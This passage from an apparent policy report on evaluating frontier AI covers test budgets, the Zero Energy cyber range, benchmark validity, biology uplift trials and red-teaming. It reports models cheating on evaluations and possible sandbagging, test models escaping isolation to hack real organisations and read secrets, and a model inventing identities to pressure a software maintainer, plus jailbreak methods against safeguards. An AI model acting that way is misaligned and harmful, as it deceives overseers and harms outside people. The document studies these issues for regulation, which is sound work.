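To look for the same effect outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could summarise earlier work when they ran out of room and submit new answers after a wrong one. In one of the experiment's two versions, they learned whether each answer was correct. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on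 the software tests by about 25%, but on a medical test every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

These methods were deliberately simple, so the results are lower bounds. An attacker might write a better scaffold or guide the model by hand. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, the attacker can also train the model further. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models was an effective safeguard, but might not survive further training. For an open model, a regulator therefore has to consider abilities that users could add or restore later.

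AISI's article treats any score that is still rising with budget as a lower bound, but it does not propose a fixed margin for testers to add for these effects. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

A regulator could derive a provisional margin from the measured gap. If more computing raises the task length sevenfold, as it did for the most capable models, a model tested only at the small budget would have to score below one-seventh of the limit. This margin covers only the effect of more computing, and it could soon be too small even for that, because the gap has been growing with each generation of models. Testing at the large budget is safer than multiplying a small-budget score.

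### The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's results of December 2026 show how much a good capability test can establish. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

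The models started on a machine attached to the network, with no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. They received no guidance beyond that goal. AISI had switched off their safeguards to measure what they could do.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
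| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

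The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million cap that AISI used for its earlier estimates of task length. At the same price per token, 2.5 million tokens would have cost less than $6. With so few tokens, the model would almost certainly have failed, and a regulator might have wrongly concluded that it lacked the capability.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network, with a Wilson interval that starts at a true success rate of 76%. The interval does not describe how often the model would succeed against other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. The simulated company was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked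 recent updates.

A setup error also limits the conclusion. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI compares their starting point to "assumed compromise", in which an attacker already has a foothold. The test therefore shows what the models can do from an internal position, but not whether they could have got there unaided. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

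No person or AI was watching the network or responding to alarms. In a real company, a security team might notice and stop a 15-hour attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Other features of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The earlier model's failure may reflect the setup as well as its ability.

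A regulator would find that both Astra models meet much of OpenAI's definition of Critical. Given a broad goal, both devised new techniques against a hardened target, though the setup error leaves some doubt about whether they carried out the whole attack. The evidence is enough to reject a claim that the models lack the capability, so approval would have to depend on safeguards and other barriers to misuse.

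Earlier results for the same model were less alarming. Irregular, a company that specialises in testing AI for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two evaluations used different targets, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they show why a regulator should not conclude that a model lacks a capability just because an evaluation did not observe it.

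### When models solve the hardest tasks

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, including the hardest tasks. It then no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. It also can't show the upper limit of their ability, because testers can find that limit only with tasks the models fail. The Astra models saturated Zero Energy in the first results AISI published from it. The institute can still compare them by time and cost, but not by success rate.

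Models now score at or near the maximum on many other tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training. Either way, a regulator has to keep renewing its tests, and a range that takes five months to build may stay useful for less time than that.

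Saturation is especially clear in METR's measurements of task length. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses their times to rate how hard each task is. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate. In simplified form, the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the model's "50% time horizon" and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, it reaches 80% only when t is h/4 or less. A horizon of eight hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work by itself.

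METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. With the new set, the upper end of the error range for the length of task Claude Opus 4.5 can handle was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old set. Understanding AI reported that the range for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and only five tasks in the set are that long or longer, according to The Decoder. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

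Even below that level, the choice of tasks often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). Fitting other reasonable curves to the data reduces the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and can double the length of task that they complete 80% of the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

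Cheating can matter more than any of these. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (range: 13 to 11,400) |

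METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. A regulator with a limit of, say, 40 hours would have had to rely on that kind of expert judgement, because the measurements were consistent with the model being either above or below the limit.

METR published new results in November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do less well at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The new tasks extend the range of measurement, but people have to grade some of them. *AI R&D-relevant model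 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still says that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Models that fail on purpose

A claim that a model can't do a dangerous task also assumes that the model was trying. A developer could train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks in order to win approval, or a model could come to hold back without anyone intending it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise testing ten methods of detecting it.

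Testers cannot yet detect sandbagging reliably. They can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks but solving harder ones of the same kind, or for signs in its written reasoning that it is holding back. A model that consistently imitates a weaker one may show neither. Training the model further on correct answers is a stronger check, because a model that already has an ability should need few examples to display it. But training can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that it was hiding anything. This matters less for an approval decision, because either way the regulator learns that a little training is enough to make the model display the dangerous ability.

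### The danger of testing

To measure a model's full ability, testers remove its safeguards, give it powerful tools and a large budget, and set it very hard tasks. In 2026 these conditions led to attacks on real organisations.

The most serious known case happened in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models taking cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, mainly to find solutions to the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

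OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that test, and some may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised. To find the limits of models' ability, testers need tasks that the models fail, but a persistent model may respond to such a task by looking for a way around it. The episode also spoiled the measurement, because models that were supposed to work separately shared their discoveries, and most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating.

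Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out. They mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while a newer model stopped. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

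AISI had its own incident that July, in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear unsolvable unless the model went beyond its limits.

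A regulator that requires dangerous-capability tests before release is also requiring someone to run models without their usual safeguards. It would therefore need containment rules that cover outside testers as well as developers. AISI is introducing tighter network controls, monitoring that can block a model's actions during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. But containment can make a test less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, whereas a real attacker's model could look up information and download tools, so the results may understate what the Astra models could do.

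## Linking test results to harm in the world

A capability evaluation shows what a model did on a set of tasks, but an approval decision depends on what would happen to people if the model were released. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures and supports the conclusion drawn from it. A result can therefore be valid for one conclusion but not for another. Zero Energy gave good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but it reveals little about the number of companies that criminals would attack with them.

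### From a score to a claim about harm

Suppose a model outscores most virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A regulator who wants to know whether releasing the model would make a deliberate epidemic more likely has to make three inferences.

Linking a test result to harm in the world takes three inferences. The first is from correct answers to a skill. The model may understand laboratory problems in general, or it may have seen these questions in training. The second is from that skill to performance in real conditions, where a user may send a blurred photograph and a confused description instead of an expert's carefully worded question. The third is from that performance to what people would do with the model. Someone who wants to cause harm has to use it, get the help it can give, and get further than they would have without it.

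*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models the methods psychologists use to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the skill it is meant to measure. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same skill, and discriminant validity if its scores do not simply follow those of tests of something else. Ecological validity is how relevant the test is to real settings, and predictive validity is how well it predicts later performance.

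Safety benchmarks often don't measure safety separately from other properties of a model, a problem known as poor discriminant validity. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

### Surrogate end points

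A benchmark score is a surrogate measure, like tumour shrinkage in cancer trials, but it is further removed from the outcome that matters.

Statisticians can validate a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, using many randomised trials that recorded both the surrogate and survival. For each trial, they calculate how much the drug changed each outcome. If drugs with larger effects on the surrogate reliably have larger effects on survival, a regulator can use the surrogate to predict the benefit of a similar new drug. Showing that patients whose tumours shrink live longer isn't enough, because those patients may have had milder cancers and might have lived longer on any treatment.

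Without this check, a plausible surrogate can be badly misleading. Heart-attack patients with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo and found that patients taking the drugs died at a higher rate.

For AI, researchers could score several models on a benchmark and run a randomised experiment on how much each one helps people with a task. The benchmark would be a useful surrogate if higher scores reliably predicted more help. A simple correlation would be weak evidence, because newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures rise together. Researchers would learn more from comparing models that differ only in the ability being tested, such as two versions of one model trained with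 and without biology papers.

Investigators could then compare the predictions with what happens after release for common harms such as fraud. They have no such outcomes to count for catastrophes, so the last part of the argument has to depend on judgement.

### What benchmarks leave out

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles published at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area.

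| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence or argument for validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions that developers gave were contestable, because they were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". About one benchmark in eight took its questions only from readily available data, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model would do with larger numbers.

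The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many that a regulator of frontier models would see. Its standards of evidence are also lenient, since developers could meet the one in the second row by arguing that their design reflected what users want.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a widely trusted test can fail. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the program's code, and it has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers came to report scores on it whenever they released a model. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped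 using it.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. Other tests checked for features that the model had not been asked to add. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

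The other flaw raised scores. The bugs and their fixes were public, and some had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI examined models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them used information from the software's release notes about a required setting.

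OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are also broken. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed many broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

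Such flaws matter more when the benchmark measures a dangerous ability. Overly strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead to a false approval, while leaked answers and lax tests could lead to a false refusal. A regulator cannot assume that these errors cancel out, so it would have to audit a benchmark before relying on it. It would have to do so again as scores approach the top, because by then faulty tasks make up much of what is left to solve. Models now reduce the work this takes. OpenAI used AI agents to inspect the tasks before its engineers reviewed them.

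### Testing people as well as models

Even a sound benchmark measures only the model, while an uplift study measures the model's effect on people by comparing how well they do a task with and without it. "Uplift" alone is vague, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the group of people and the comparison. A model might help novices a lot but experts hardly at all, or be much more helpful than a library but only slightly more helpful than an older model.

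Vaccaro and colleagues would have at least three groups attempt the same tasks: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone group shows whether people with the model contributed anything or merely passed on its answers. The main measure is the success of people with the model divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 5 means the model made people five times as successful.

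The ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it is easy to understand but can mislead. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but adds only 4 successes per 1,000 attempts, while a rise from 20% to 40% is twofold and adds 200. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but in a small study one lucky success could produce it. A regulator should also look at the two rates.

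METR's trial of software developers is the best-known case in which the results of an uplift study diverged from benchmark scores. In early 2025, when models were already doing well on coding benchmarks, 16 experienced developers brought METR 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers believed the tools made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a range of 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) recounts.

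METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Any regulator that wants a comparison group without AI will face the same problem as people come to rely on these tools.

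In a 2026 pilot, METR compared two models on one fixed task, making a program for training AI run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold gain in speed. A regulator could use this design to compare a new model with one it has already approved. It would also need to measure the total gain from the original baseline, because three successive gains of that size would multiply to almost sixfold.

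In the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio concluded that pre-release tests often fail to predict how models perform in practice.

### Biology on the screen and in the laboratory

Developers and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. For years, benchmark results were reassuring because they showed that models knew less than experts. That changed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

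Novices with a model also do well on biology tasks done on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for written tests, and 47 with scientific backgrounds for tasks that involved programming. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models did even better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

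The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

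The researchers' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did help with parts of the work. On the most basic core task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

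Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why the benchmark and trial results differ. Experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes practical knowledge that text conveys poorly, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants may also have used the models badly. For example, forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

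Older benchmarks may also miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday lab work, because they use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks with raw data from routine experiments.

Stronger models could change the result if novices failed because the models gave bad advice, but better advice may not help novices much if they failed for lack of manual skill.

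Some of the advice was bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a study by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. It focused on a planning step in one core task, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them then used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, not the 21% implied by the original figures.

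That rate may overstate how well novices do, because those who made a workable plan were perhaps the more able ones. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it weakens the argument that manual skill is a barrier no model can lower. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that current models can give accurate guidance through a real procedure of this kind.

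Studies with stronger models and more skilled people also show larger effects, though they measure only written work. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans that scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

### What a null result rules out

The laboratory trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show whether the models made a difference. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the uncertainty range for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut novices' 6.6% chance of success to about a quarter of that, or raised it to about 17%.

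Whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. In this trial, that would have meant a success rate of about 33%. The data clearly rule out an increase that large for these novices and these models, but they don't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

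The trial was too small because its designers had expected many more people to succeed, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. By pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues got a somewhat more informative estimate, that models increase success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered beforehand.

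Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for researchers who want to claim safety. The researchers would choose the largest acceptable effect before the study begins, and claim safety only if the whole range of plausible effects falls within that limit. Small studies produce wide ranges, so they would make it harder for a developer to claim safety. Under an ordinary significance test, a developer could improve its chance of finding "no significant difference" by recruiting fewer people.

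A null result also goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. By December 2026, the strongest models were well over a year newer than most of those the participants had used. The success rate without models should stay useful longer, and future trials can use it to plan how many people they need.

The trial also does not establish a worst case, even for the models it tested. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study at home and worked alone. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and the organisers had supplied the materials and simplified some of the work. METR notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. This trial left out trained scientists, who may be closer to being able to cause a catastrophe.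 Trials with scientists would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

### Predictions before release, checks afterwards

Experts cannot reliably judge from benchmarks what people will achieve in practice. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the laboratory results came out. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard novices would find the work, which benchmark scores don't measure.

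The same survey also covered the last inference, from laboratory skill to harm. Respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. A regulator could use such figures to set a limit on uplift, but nobody can check them the way Parry and colleagues could check the predictions about the trial.

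A validated test would have a record of correct predictions. Before releasing a model, the developer would use the model's benchmark scores to predict something researchers could later observe, such as the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks with the model's help. The developer would register a 90% range for the result and the scoring method with the regulator, and researchers would then run the trial. If, across such trials, about nine in ten results fell within the developer's ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, the regulator would have grounds to rely on the benchmark for the next model.

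Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula for such predictions, in which uplift is a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks. Researchers would estimate the weights from earlier trials and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high. There are currently far too few trials to estimate the weights, since estimating ten weights takes more than ten results. The formula would also have to predict the effects of models stronger than any in the data, where the relationship between scores and uplift is most likely to change.

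The trials need safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and those stand-ins need validating too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that performance on a stand-in should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks before researchers apply it more widely. That is a low standard for an approval decision, because when a stand-in just meets it, the typical error in predicting performance on those tasks is still 87% as large as it would be from guessing the average every time.

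More trials are affordable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Staffing was the greater constraint, because the trial took four people more than a year. METR's article proposes large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. Most of the cost is fixed, so each trial could include several models of different strengths and yield several comparisons.

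This schedule means releasing some models before anyone has checked the predictions about them. METR's article allows this only where a developer can still tighten the safeguards if a later trial goes badly. The schedule would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for one that could cause a catastrophe within a few months of use. Those models would need the trial before approval.

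A regulator that follows up only the models it approves may discover that some were unsafe, but it will never learn whether the models it refused were safe. Its tests could then become stricter than necessary without anyone noticing. Including some refused models in the trials, under the same controls, would let the regulator measure both kinds of error.

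## Red-teaming and the testing of safeguards

A model with dangerous capabilities may still be fit for release if its safeguards stop people from misusing those capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of trusted partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The case for releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on how hard its safeguards were to defeat.

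Testers of safeguards look for the worst case, because attackers who find a method that works will keep using it. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how well safeguards will hold up. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without searching for their own.

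### How a red-team exercise works

The organisers begin by choosing which harms and which defences to test. Safeguards usually come in several layers, such as refusal training and classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. Testing only one layer can give a very different result from testing them all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its other safeguards off, refused only 5.8% of a set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports no universal jailbreak in attacks on the same model with its safeguards on. The two tests also used different prompts, and OpenAI's were designed to beat its earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of OpenAI's prompts, but a set chosen for defeating older models exaggerates the improvement in a newer one.

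Four private companies tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, using human experts and automated tools. OpenAI let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. Its own red team could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Ordinary users see none of this, so testers who do can search for jailbreaks more efficiently than a criminal could.

Time is often short before a launch. In the June 2026 executive order, the US government asks companies to give it new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Some testing continues between launches. OpenAI describes AISI's red-teaming of its biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a chatbot first refused to explain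 how to make a lethal mixture, but gave a recipe after the AISI team used its own software to send it thousands of automated prompts.

The organisers also need to decide what counts as success. For GPT-6 Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability remained, since some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Without agreed criteria, people can disagree about whether the same outputs show that the safeguards failed. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what he said was a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs came from a different model and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

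Finally, the testers report what they found. OpenAI asks them to submit full records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix each failure.

### Hours to failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a flaw that was already public. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

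Progress on safeguards was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI's red team, which Davies leads, found that more capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, and that the effort developers put into their defences mattered much more. Users of models with openly available weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters, so a regulator could hardly base approval on those safeguards.

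In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It took six hours of expert work (Yellow, *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*) and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private companies spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AISI made some progress towards one during its initial testing (Improve the News, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*).

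The length of a single search is a very imprecise estimate of the average. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour, one search that took seven hours is consistent with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. Ten separate searches averaging seven hours would narrow the range to between 4 and 15 hours.

Expert hours are also becoming harder to interpret as software takes over the search. Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool may need much less time than one without it, so a regulator should ask what tools the testers had. Computing time is another measure of effort. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000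 hours on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. That is a large effort, but the figure does not show how many different kinds of attack OpenAI tried.

### When a search finds nothing

How much a clean result shows depends on how hard the testers looked. Suppose a safeguard has a flaw that would take a team 500 hours to find on average, again with an equal chance of finding it in each hour. A 40-hour exercise would miss it 92% of the time. If a team works for 1,000 hours and finds nothing, the regulator can be 95% confident that the average time needed is more than about 330 hours. It can then compare that figure with the number of hours the attacker in the threat model could spend.

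This calculation is too optimistic for long searches, because a team tries its best ideas first and finds less in later hours. Ten teams with different methods will probably find more than one team working ten times as long. Most members of the public will be less skilled than professional testers, but together they can put in more time. If 10,000 people each spend an hour trying to break a new chatbot, they put in ten times as many hours as a 1,000-hour exercise.

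Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how much skill matters. They built attacks by combining known methods, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and having an experienced red-teamer design 500 more. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
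|---|---|---|---|
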